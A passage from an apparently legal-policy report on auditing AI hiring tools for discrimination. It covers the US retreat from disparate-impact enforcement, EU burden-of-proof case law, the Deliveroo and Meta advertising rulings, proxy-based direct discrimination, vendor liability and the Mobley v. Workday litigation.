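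Until 2005 the EEOC discouraged employers from asking employees directly for this information. Its original instructions told employers to classify employees by looking at them or by how the community regarded them. The agency then made self-identification the preferred method. Employers usually put the questions to applicants on a separate, voluntary form. Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein (2026), lawyers at the employment firm Littler, advise employers in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* to keep self-identification voluntary and to use the answers only for reporting or for auditing themselves, never in a decision about a person, whether to help or to harm. This is close to the rule in Britain's paragraph 8, though the American version has developed largely through agency practice and legal advice.

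### The federal retreat since April 2025

In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability under any law. The EEOC has since stopped investigating on the basis of disparate impact, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Justice Department whether the agency's long-standing reading of Title VII was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of the employers' likely intent, and so push them to hire by race to avoid being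 sued.

Its main example is the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used a written exam to choose candidates for promotion. White firefighters did better than the others, and the city discarded the results, partly because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that discarding them was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose such a claim. The Office takes the case as proof that the threat of liability leads employers to discriminate. But the ruling can equally support better auditing, since an employer that has examined whether its test is justified is less likely to discard the results over a raw disparity alone.

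The opinion would keep disparate-impact claims but narrow them so that they serve mainly to uncover hidden intent. Employers would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the Office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are related to the job. Claimants would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, and produce evidence of an equally effective alternative that would reduce it. Under this approach, a scoring model with any plausible connection to the work would be very hard to challenge.

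That reading is hard to reconcile with the history set out in the opinion itself. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma or a test score unrelated to the work, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, in text that does not mention intent and that puts the burden on the employer to show that a challenged practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".

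The EEOC is now withdrawing the Guidelines in two parts. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that one action would rescind the interpretive part, including the advice on how to validate a test, without public comment. Law360 reported in October that a rescission, apparently this one, had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawing the duty to keep applicant records needs a separate proposal, open to public comment, and the duty remains in place. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, told federal contractors in June to treat their collection of applicants' self-identification data as fully in effect. It also reported that the White House's regulatory office had renewed approval of the record-keeping until June 2029. That date may not be reliable, since the National Law Review mentions an unidentified June approval that the government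 corrected within days of posting.

On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending the EEO-1 and its five companion reports. The vote started a rulemaking process but did not change employers' obligations, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026). The public submitted nearly 3,000 comments before the consultation closed in late August, according to Law360's *EEOC Plan To End Data Surveys Draws About 3K Comments*. The regulation requires employers to file by 30 September each year, but the EEOC had not opened its filing portal by the time of the vote.

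The Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for the federal government's own hiring, removed its references to the Guidelines on 31 July. On 21 August, the Labor Department's contracting office published a final rule retiring the form on which contractors had to invite applicants and employees to disclose a disability (Littler, *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability*, 2026). The rule matters for audits because it removes an officially approved way for contractors to ask about disability before a job offer, which the Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids.

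| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disparate-impact claims under Title VII | In force |
| Executive Order 14281 | In force; directs federal agencies, not courts or private claimants |
| Justice Department opinion | Issued; does not have the force of law |
| Uniform Guidelines: interpretation and validation | Rescission under White House review; no final rule |
| Uniform Guidelines: applicant records | In force; separate rescission planned |
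| EEO-1 and related reports | Rescission proposed; no final rule |
| References to the Guidelines in federal hiring rules | Removed by an interim final rule |
| Contractors' disability self-identification form | Ended by a final rule |

### Whether collecting the data is itself suspect

European restrictions on ethnic data rest mostly on privacy and the memory of persecution. In its proposed rule of 23 July, the EEOC's majority argues instead that the main danger is that employers will look at the numbers and discriminate to change them (EEOC, 2026).

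The majority's argument is partly constitutional. When the government classifies people by race, American courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the classification to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The majority argues that the EEO-1 makes employers sort their staff by race on the government's behalf, and that it cannot be narrowly tailored because it applies to every large employer, even those nobody has accused of wrongdoing. The EEOC could still demand data from a particular employer while investigating a complaint.

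The majority also criticises the categories. "Asian" includes both Koreans and Indians, so the report cannot show whether an employer favours one over the other. The boundaries have also changed. Instructions from 1973 and 1974 counted people with origins in the Indian subcontinent as white. These criticisms are fair and apply to any audit that uses the same categories, but they are better reasons to refine the categories than to stop collecting the data.

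The most straightforward objection to the EEO-1 is its cost. Using the EEOC's estimates, the National Law Review puts the burden on employers at 5.2 million hours and about $273 million a year, or roughly 47 hours and $2,500 for each of the 110,000 employers the agency expects to file. The agency itself spends about $3.9 million a year on the report.

Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the Commission, voted against the proposal. According to Seyfarth, she responded that there is no evidence that filing an EEO-1 causes employers to discriminate. The proposed rule contains little evidence against this. It cites a case in which a jury could find that a hospital company dismissed a white male executive because of his race or sex while trying to diversify its leadership, and another in which a man sued IBM over diversity targets tied to executives' pay. Both cases concern goals that the companies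 set for themselves, and neither shows that the EEO-1, which tens of thousands of other companies also file, led to those goals.

Kotagal also argued that workforce data help the EEOC see patterns that individual complaints do not reveal and decide which complaints deserve a wider investigation. This argument is especially strong for automated hiring, because an applicant rejected by a scoring model sees only their own rejection, usually without an explanation, and has little reason to suspect discrimination. If the agency waits for a complaint before requesting data, it may never request any. When it does request data, it can obtain only what the employer has recorded, so the planned repeal of the applicant-record requirement could damage audits more than the end of the EEO-1.

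### Private claims and state reporting

None of these agency actions repeals Title VII. The EEOC (2026) says it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the Guidelines were never the source of an employer's liability. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims in court, as some did against the recruitment software company Workday. In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the Justice Department's arguments when they defend such claims. If the Supreme Court accepted those arguments, it would change the law, which an agency opinion cannot do.

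Withdrawing the Guidelines also takes away an accepted method for employers to prove that a test relates to the job, as the National Law Review points out. An employer whose tool produces a disparity will still have to justify it, but without an official standard to follow. The same article warns against destroying old records, since a company may need them to defend itself.

American lawyers advise clients to continue their audits through legal counsel, so that attorney-client privilege can keep the analysis confidential if an applicant sues. This makes it safer for employers to look for problems, but regulators, applicants and researchers may never learn what the audits found.

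State law is moving in the opposite direction from federal policy. California, Massachusetts and Illinois already require employers to report workforce demographics, pay or both, as Paretti and colleagues note, and Illinois requires data for each employee instead of totals. Colorado passed a law in 2026, HB 26-1207, to preserve the EEO-1 at state level. From 1 July 2027, certain private employers with at least 100 workers must send the data to the Colorado Secretary of State, even if the federal government abolishes the report. The law uses the format as of 1 March 2026, so later changes to the federal form will not affect the state report. But Colorado's reports, like the EEO-1, count employees and not applicants, which is their main limitation for anyone auditing a hiring tool. New York City's audit law, by contrast, requires selection rates.

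## Proving indirect discrimination without complete statistics

In the European Union, an applicant can bring a discrimination claim over a hiring tool without knowing its selection rates. The applicant first has to present facts that make discrimination plausible, and the employer then has to disprove it. Many cases depend on which facts a court will accept as sufficient when nobody has counted the applicants by group.

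### The stages of a claim

Three directives set the rules for employment, and member states have to give effect to them in national law.

| Directive | Protected attributes | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Article 8 |
| 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Article 10 |
| 2006/54 | Sex | Article 19 |

The three EU directives define indirect discrimination in nearly identical terms. Under Directive 2000/43, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 2 Concept of discrimination* (2000), it occurs where an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The employer has a defence if a legitimate aim objectively justifies the practice and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. Directive 2000/78 applies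 the same test to the four attributes it covers, and adds a defence for disability where national law obliges the employer to remove the disadvantage through adjustments. Directive 2006/54 compares people of one sex with people of the other.

The claimant first identifies the neutral practice, such as a filter, a score threshold or the weight a model gives to career gaps. Intent is irrelevant, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) tells employers that they are responsible even if a recruitment algorithm discriminates by accident. An applicant who cannot inspect a scoring model may not know which feature lowered their score, and so may have to challenge the whole model.

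The claimant then has to show facts from which a court may presume that the practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If the court accepts these facts, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. The employer can answer that the disadvantage does not exist or that it is justified.

Justification has three parts. A hospital that marks down surgeons with long career gaps could name patient safety as its legitimate aim. It would then have to show that the rule is suitable, meaning that surgeons who have been away do perform worse. Finally, it would have to show that the rule is necessary, which it could not do if a refresher course or a practical test would protect patients as well and exclude fewer women. A vendor's evidence that its scores predict job performance helps to show suitability, but it does not show whether a milder alternative would work.

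### How large a disadvantage has to be

EU law has no numerical threshold like the American four-fifths rule. In its older sex discrimination cases, the Court of Justice asked whether a rule affected a "considerably" larger percentage of women than men, without saying how much larger.

*Seymour-Smith* (1999) shows how uncertain that test can be. The United Kingdom allowed employees to claim for unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met in 1985, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice said these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted over a long period. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had persisted long enough, but they accepted the government's justification for the rule.

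The Court held in *CHEZ* (2015) that the directives' phrase "particular disadvantage" is not limited to serious or obvious cases of inequality. The word "would" in the definition of indirect discrimination lets a court consider the effects a practice is liable to have before anyone has measured them. According to the preambles to Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78, national law may allow claimants to prove indirect discrimination by any means, including statistics.

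The claimant still has to identify the right group. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish finance company demanded extra identification from a loan customer born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, although he was a Danish citizen. The Court found no direct or indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, because the company asked the same of everyone born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, whatever their ethnicity. Directive 2000/43 (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2000) also excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. An employer's records often allow only a comparison between applicants born in Denmark and those born elsewhere, which may therefore not be enough to support a claim about ethnicity.

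### When the claimant lacks the figures

The Court of Justice first dealt with an opaque decision system in *Danfoss* (1989). The Danish manufacturer paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements, partly for flexibility and training. According to ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), employees saw the amount they received, but only the employer knew the criteria for the supplements. Their union collected wage data for 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85% more on average.

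In *Danfoss*, published in Spanish as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sentencia de 17.10.1989* (1989), the Court considered a pay system that totally lacked transparency. It held that if a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that such a system does not discriminate. She does not have to identify the criterion responsible. The same reasoning suits a scoring model whose workings the applicant cannot inspect. But the union in *Danfoss* had group figures, which are harder for a rejected applicant to obtain. Colleagues can compare payslips, but applicants seldom know who else applied.

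Galina Meister, who was born in Russia, held a degree in systems engineering that Germany recognised as equivalent to a German one. In 2006 she applied for a job as a software developer at Speech Design. The company rejected her, soon published a similar advertisement, and rejected her again when she reapplied, both times without an interview or an explanation. She suspected discrimination because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the successful candidate's file.

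According to the press release *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2012), the Court ruled that Meister, a job applicant, had no right to find out whether the company had hired someone else. But a refusal to disclose any information may be one of the factors that support a presumption of discrimination. The German courts could also consider that she was qualified for the job and that the company had twice declined to interview her. The Court had reached a similar result a year earlier in *Kelly*, about a man who wanted to see the qualifications of the people a university had chosen over him. *Proving discrimination* (Mealha, 2026) summarises these cases as holding that the EU's anti-discrimination directives give no right of access to such information, but that a refusal to disclose it must not jeopardise the directives' objectives.

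*Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019) was more favourable to claimants. Minoo Schuch-Ghannadan had worked at the Medical University of Vienna on a series of fixed-term contracts. Austrian law allowed universities to keep part-time staff on such contracts for longer than full-time staff, and she argued that this disadvantaged women because more women work part-time. According to Sand's training presentation on the case, Schuch-Ghannadan lacked figures for the affected staff, so she relied on statistics for the whole Austrian labour market. The Court accepted that a claimant can establish a presumption of discrimination with general statistics if more specific ones are unavailable or difficult to obtain.

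An applicant could use the same approach against a model that penalises career gaps, by citing national figures on how many women and men take them. She would still have to know that the model penalises gaps, whereas in Vienna the disputed rule was printed in a statute.

No one in *CHEZ* had counted individuals by ethnicity. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed the meters in one mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa six or seven metres up, where residents could not read them, but had placed them at about 1.7 metres in other districts. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the mostly Roma district and was not Roma herself, complained of discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin.

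The Court pointed to several facts from which the Bulgarian court could presume discrimination. The company had used the practice only in districts known to be mainly Roma. It had told the national equality body that Roma were mostly responsible for tampering with meters, and it produced no evidence of tampering because it considered the tampering common knowledge. The Court also allowed Nikolova to rely on the disadvantage to her Roma neighbours, since she suffered it with them. This reasoning depended on the district's ethnic makeup being well known. A postcode in a hiring model could support a similar inference where one group is heavily concentrated, but it is weak evidence of sex or disability.

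### Whether an employer gains by not collecting data

An employer that records applicants' protected attributes and finds an impact ratio of 0.74 has created the evidence a claimant needs, and it would have no such document to disclose if it had not recorded them.

Meister's case gives some support to this argument. The National Law Review reports that Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim after the case returned there, finding that the company's refusal to disclose information could not by itself establish a presumption of discrimination. She had no other evidence that the court considered sufficient. In the Dutch article *Het kip-ei-probleem van prima facie bewijs bij discriminatie*, Veldman (2012) doubts that national courts can achieve the directives' aims when claimants have no right to information.

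Few applicants who believe they faced discrimination take action, so an employer that waits for complaints will usually receive none. The *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) of the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, reports a survey in which 14% of respondents said they had faced discrimination when looking for work. Only 4% of those people had taken any step such as contacting an association, a lawyer or the ombudsman, or going to court.

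Once a claimant has raised a presumption of discrimination from outside evidence, an employer without figures has none to rebut it with. It will also struggle to prove that its practice was necessary if it never compared that practice with a milder one. A German court applied this logic to pay in June 2024. DLA Piper's *Equal pay* (2024) explains that an employer may rely only on pay criteria that the court can understand and verify, and that vagueness counts against the employer. EU legislators have gone further on pay. Under Directive 2023/970, which member states had to implement by June 2026, an employer that breaches its transparency duties generally bears the burden of proving that it did not discriminate. Rejected applicants have no equivalent rule for hiring decisions.

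Courts may also distinguish between an employer that hides information and one that never had it. Speech Design knew whom it had hired, whereas a Danish employer has no record of applicants' ethnicity because the law forbids it to ask. A court could hardly penalise the Danish employer for lacking that record. The excuse is weaker for data on sex, which most European employers may record if they have a proper purpose. It is weaker still for information about the tool itself, such as its criteria, thresholds and test results, because these are not personal data about applicants.

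An employer probably benefits from lacking complete statistics when the claimant is a single rejected applicant with only a suspicion of discrimination. This advantage shrinks when a union or campaign group can study the system from outside, as happened with Deliveroo and Facebook.

### Deliveroo's rider ranking

Three trade unions took Deliveroo's Italian company to the Bologna tribunal over the system that decided when its food delivery riders could book shifts. The system ranked riders by reliability and by how often they worked busy weekend evenings. Every Monday the best-ranked riders could book from 11:00, while the rest had to wait until 15:00 or 17:00, when fewer good shifts were left. A rider who cancelled less than 24 hours before a shift, or failed to log in for it, could lose reliability points.

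The unions argued that the rule punished strikers, because a rider who joined a strike at short notice would lose points just like one who overslept. They supported this with the company's descriptions of the ranking. They did not count how many union members worked as riders or how many shifts those members had lost.

On 31 December 2020 the tribunal found indirect discrimination. It held that a potential disadvantage was enough, so the unions did not have to produce a rider who had lost work. Deliveroo had not explained in detail how the ranking worked. The tribunal also noted that the company made exceptions for some absences, including those caused by work accidents and app faults, so it could have considered other reasons but chose not to. The tribunal ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and to publish the decision.

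Deliveroo had already dropped the booking system in November 2020. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the company €2.5 million over its handling of riders' data, including its use of algorithms. A court in Palermo reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about the ranking used by Foodinho, which runs the delivery platform Glovo in Italy.

The Bologna tribunal treated union activity as a protected belief, but not every European court would. In *LF v SCRL*, a 2022 case about a headscarf, the Court of Justice said that "religion or belief" in Directive 2000/78 does not cover trade union beliefs, so strikers need protection under national law. That ruling has less effect on the method of proof. Anyone who reads a rule that penalises every late cancellation can see how it will affect strikers, but reading a CV-scoring model with hundreds of features would seldom reveal its effect on women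 so plainly.

### Facebook's job advertisements

Global Witness, a campaign organisation, tested Facebook by buying advertisements for real jobs. It did not ask Facebook to favour women or men, and let the platform's delivery algorithm choose the audience. In an early British test, men made up 96% of the people shown an advertisement for mechanics and 75% of those shown one for pilots. Women made up 95% of those shown an advertisement for nursery nurses and 77% of those shown one for psychologists.

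Global Witness repeated the test in other countries. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, in the combined results for 2022 and 2023, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs and women 78.6% of the audience for stereotypically female ones. The organisation did not need anyone's personal details, because Facebook shows advertisers what share of their audience is male or female.

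An advertisement shown mainly to women proves little by itself, since more women than men might have been online that day. That explanation fails if another advertisement, for a mechanic's job, is shown mainly to men, unless the audience changed between the two. The test does not show how the algorithm produced the difference, or how many of the women who didn't see the mechanic's job would have been qualified for it or would have applied.

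Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which decides discrimination complaints. On 18 February 2025 the Institute found that Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated on grounds of gender. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in* that the tests raised a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds. The decision is the strongest argument so far against the idea that a company is safer if it does not check for discrimination, although it concerns a platform that already holds data on its users' sex.

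The Institute's findings do not bind Meta, but experts cited in Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* say a court would have to take them into account if the dispute went further. Dotto also reports that Meta had already changed its algorithm for job advertisements in the United States after lawsuits there. In a European court, that change would be useful evidence that a less discriminatory method was available.

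Global Witness and two women's organisations complained to France's ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits. Their tests included an advert for a childcare job, whose audience was 94% female, and one for a pilot's job, whose audience was 85% male. In decision 2025-182 of 10 October 2025, the ombudsman found that these results, read with research on algorithmic discrimination, raised a presumption of indirect sex discrimination. Men were missing childcare jobs and women were missing pilots' jobs, and the ombudsman added that women could be further disadvantaged if the jobs they did not see paid better.

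The ombudsman gave Meta three months to report how it would make job advertisements non-discriminatory. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. The ombudsman's April 2026 account of the case records no response, though the deadline had passed. The ombudsman's recommendations are not binding, but if a company ignores them, the ombudsman can order measures by a set date and then publish a special report naming the company. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the Dutch or French complaint.

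The same ombudsman used a different kind of evidence in decision 2025-086, about a French platform that pays people for small online tasks such as data entry. The ombudsman commissioned researchers to analyse the platform's algorithms and the workers' circumstances. The investigation found that the platform discriminated in recruitment by nationality, place of residence and the location of workers' bank accounts. The researchers also found that an opaque scoring system could take points from workers and so reduce their income. The ombudsman concluded that this risked indirect discrimination against economically vulnerable people, whom French law protects but the EU directives do not. An investigator with access to the system can therefore establish more than an outsider who sees only results.

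### Whether a proxy can discriminate directly

Lawyers have mostly assumed that a tool can discriminate only indirectly if it does not use a protected attribute. Philipp Hacker, for example, treats indirect discrimination as the more important category for algorithms in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth dispute this assumption in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), drawing mainly on British and EU law. They accept that many biased tools discriminate indirectly, but argue that some discriminate directly.

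Whether discrimination is classed as direct or indirect matters because an employer generally cannot justify direct discrimination. There are limited exceptions, for instance where a job genuinely requires a person of one sex, and Directive 2000/78 allows employers to justify some direct discrimination based on age. Outside these exceptions, evidence that a model predicts performance well would be no defence.

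Part of their argument concerns criteria so closely tied to an attribute that using them amounts to using the attribute. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused on that ground. It did not matter that most women applying for a job are not pregnant. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age swim for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so the House of Lords found that the council had directly discriminated against a man of 61, despite its harmless motive.

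Amazon's experimental CV-ranking model, which the company abandoned, seems to fit this pattern. Reuters reported in 2018 that it had marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Few men would lose points for either reason.

The argument also applies to bias that a model learns from people. British courts find direct discrimination where a protected attribute influenced a decision-maker, even unconsciously. If managers gave women lower ratings because of their sex, and a developer trained a model on those ratings, the model may repeat the managers' discrimination through features other than sex. Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that such discrimination should not automatically count as indirect just because it reaches the applicant through software.

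It is unclear how closely a criterion must be linked to a protected attribute before using it counts as direct discrimination. Men have career gaps too, so a model that penalises gaps is indirectly discriminatory on almost any view. In *Jyske Finans*, the Court refused to equate country of birth with ethnic origin, which suggests that it will demand a very close link. In *CHEZ*, however, it left open a finding of direct discrimination if the company had chosen a district for reasons connected with its residents' ethnicity.

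The Facebook case falls somewhere between these. Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use gender as one of its data points, yet the Dutch Institute found only indirect discrimination. If the algorithm did not show a woman an advertisement for a mechanic's job partly because her profile recorded her as female, there is a good argument that this was direct discrimination, and that Meta could not defend it by showing that men click on such advertisements more often.

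An auditor can sometimes prove direct discrimination without selection rates, because a rule that deducts points for the word "women's" can be enough by itself. But many models contain no such rule and instead combine dozens of weak signals that together predict sex fairly well. To measure how closely that combination tracks sex, the auditor would need applications from people whose sex is known.

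## What employers and vendors answer for, and what the EU AI Act adds

Most employers buy their hiring tools, so an employer sued by a rejected applicant has often neither written nor seen the scoring rule. European discrimination law still holds the employer responsible. Vendors are harder to hold liable, and the most advanced attempt to do so is an American lawsuit against Workday. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will impose duties on vendors too, but it does not give applicants a right to compensation.

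### Employers and vendors in Europe

The EU's discrimination directives cover selection criteria and recruitment conditions. An employer that uses a vendor's scores to decide whom to interview has made them its own selection criterion. In *Dekker*, the pregnancy case, the Court of Justice also held that national law may not make an employer's liability depend on fault. Germany's Federal Labour Court took a similar view of outsourcing in 2004, when it held an employer responsible for a job advertisement that was not gender-neutral, even though the public employment agency had published it.

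British law reaches the same result. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to stop an employee from discriminating, but that defence does not cover the effects of the employer's own selection rule. Asking a vendor for an audit certificate is sensible, and the employer may later use the audit to help justify the tool, but the certificate alone will not defeat a claim.

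A British applicant suing the vendor could argue that it acted as the employer's agent, since the Equality Act makes agents liable for discrimination they commit with the principal's authority. But in *Kemeh* (2014), the Court of Appeal refused to treat a contractor's employee as the Ministry of Defence's agent merely because the work benefited the Ministry. Selling a service to an employer is therefore not enough. The argument is stronger against a vendor whose program sends rejections before anyone at the employer has seen them than against one whose program only displays a score.

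The applicant could also allege that the vendor helped the employer to discriminate. Under the Equality Act, the vendor is liable for this only if it helped knowingly, so a vendor that never tested its model for sex bias can argue that it did not know of any. Vendors therefore have a more direct legal incentive than employers to remain unaware of bias.

Recruitment agencies are easier to hold liable in Britain, because the Equality Act 2010 bars anyone who finds work for people, or workers for employers, from discriminating in providing that service. A company that only licenses software to employers probably falls outside this rule. In Germany, the Federal Labour Court held in 2014 that an applicant can claim statutory compensation for discrimination only from the employer, even if a recruitment firm handled the applications.

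Employers can pass some of the cost to vendors by contract, for example by having the vendor promise to reimburse any compensation the employer has to pay. Vendors' standard terms often cap these reimbursements, and the applicant is not a party to the contract. An audit benefits more from clauses that entitle the employer to see which features the tool uses, how the vendor tested it and what happened to each applicant's score.

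Newer EU law leaves most of this gap open. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but according to its preamble, discrimination alone does not trigger liability. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Data protection law may help applicants in some cases. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency itself made an automated decision when a bank relied heavily on its score. The same could apply to a hiring vendor whose score effectively decides who gets an interview, unless the vendor merely processes data on the employer's instructions. An applicant could then claim compensation from the vendor for the GDPR breach, but not for the discrimination itself.

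### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday itself, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 for lack of detail but allowed him to file an amended one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

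The federal statutes Mobley relies on forbid discrimination by an "employer", which they define to include an employer's agents. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be such an agent. She reasoned that an employer cannot escape liability by handing a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, to someone else. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's clients did this, in part because he received some rejections in the middle of the night. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied at 12:55.

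Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it without telling its clients. The clients would lack the intent needed for a claim of intentional discrimination, so if the vendor could not be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be. She contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40. The spreadsheet program's maker is not an agent, because its product has no role in deciding whom to hire.

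Her test depends on what the software does, so a vendor's liability may vary with the features a client switches on. She rejected Mobley's alternative argument that Workday is an employment agency, because he found the vacancies himself. His claims of intentional discrimination failed because he had not alleged that Workday intended the discrimination. His claim that Workday aided discrimination under California law also failed, because he had not named an employer that discriminated or explained how Workday knew of it. A British claimant would face a similar obstacle.

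The disparate-impact claims survived on thin statistics. Lin compared Mobley's 100 rejections to a single employer turning away 100 qualified applicants like him. That was enough at a stage when the court assumes the allegations are true, but it would not be enough at trial. Mobley's applications all shared the same CV, and something in it unrelated to race, age or disability could explain the rejections.

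In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people join by opting in. The proposed group was everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Workday objected that employers use its tools differently and that applicants differ in their qualifications. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) held that these differences did not matter yet, because the central question of whether the recommendation system disadvantages applicants over 40 was the same for everyone. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so members did not need to show that they would otherwise have got the job.

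One of the tools in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Workday argued that this was not a recommendation. Lin disagreed, noting that Workday's website advertised "job recommendations". In July 2025 she extended the group to applicants screened with tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, and more than 15,000 did.

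Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC had filed a brief in the Workday case, citing its since-deleted guidance on algorithms. The agency's later retreat from disparate impact did not stop the lawsuit, because the claimants are private individuals.

On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the claimants' request for Workday's bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose was legal advice and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. The law firm Houston Harbaugh says the privilege also covers the testing code and results. Beeler held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet.

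Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because Workday has no legal right to demand them. Some of those customers had already told the claimants to ask Workday. Because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, the court did order it to produce its own EEO-1 reports and federal contractor filings. However, EEO-1 reports cannot supply the missing selection rates.

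On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed the claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed. Workday had argued that California law could not protect applicants who live in other states and applied for jobs there. Lin held that it could, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, stress another part of the ruling, that under California law the vendor is liable for its own conduct. Claimants therefore do not first have to show that a particular employer is liable, the requirement on which Mobley's earlier aiding claim failed.

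In the same ruling, Lin let the claimants proceed with a claim that the tools use proxies for disability, such as medical leave or gaps in employment. Lin struck out, on procedural grounds, both a new claim about Asian American applicants and a new theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the tools on its own applicants. Workday told Reuters that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests rigorously for harm to protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The claimants cannot check those tests because of the privilege ruling.

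The age claim still has one legal weakness, because federal appeals courts in two other regions have held that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Lin has ruled that applicants can, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday can raise it again after a final judgment.

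*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the claimants were asking to represent a wider class. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to dissolve the age collective. If she does, its members would have to sue individually, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

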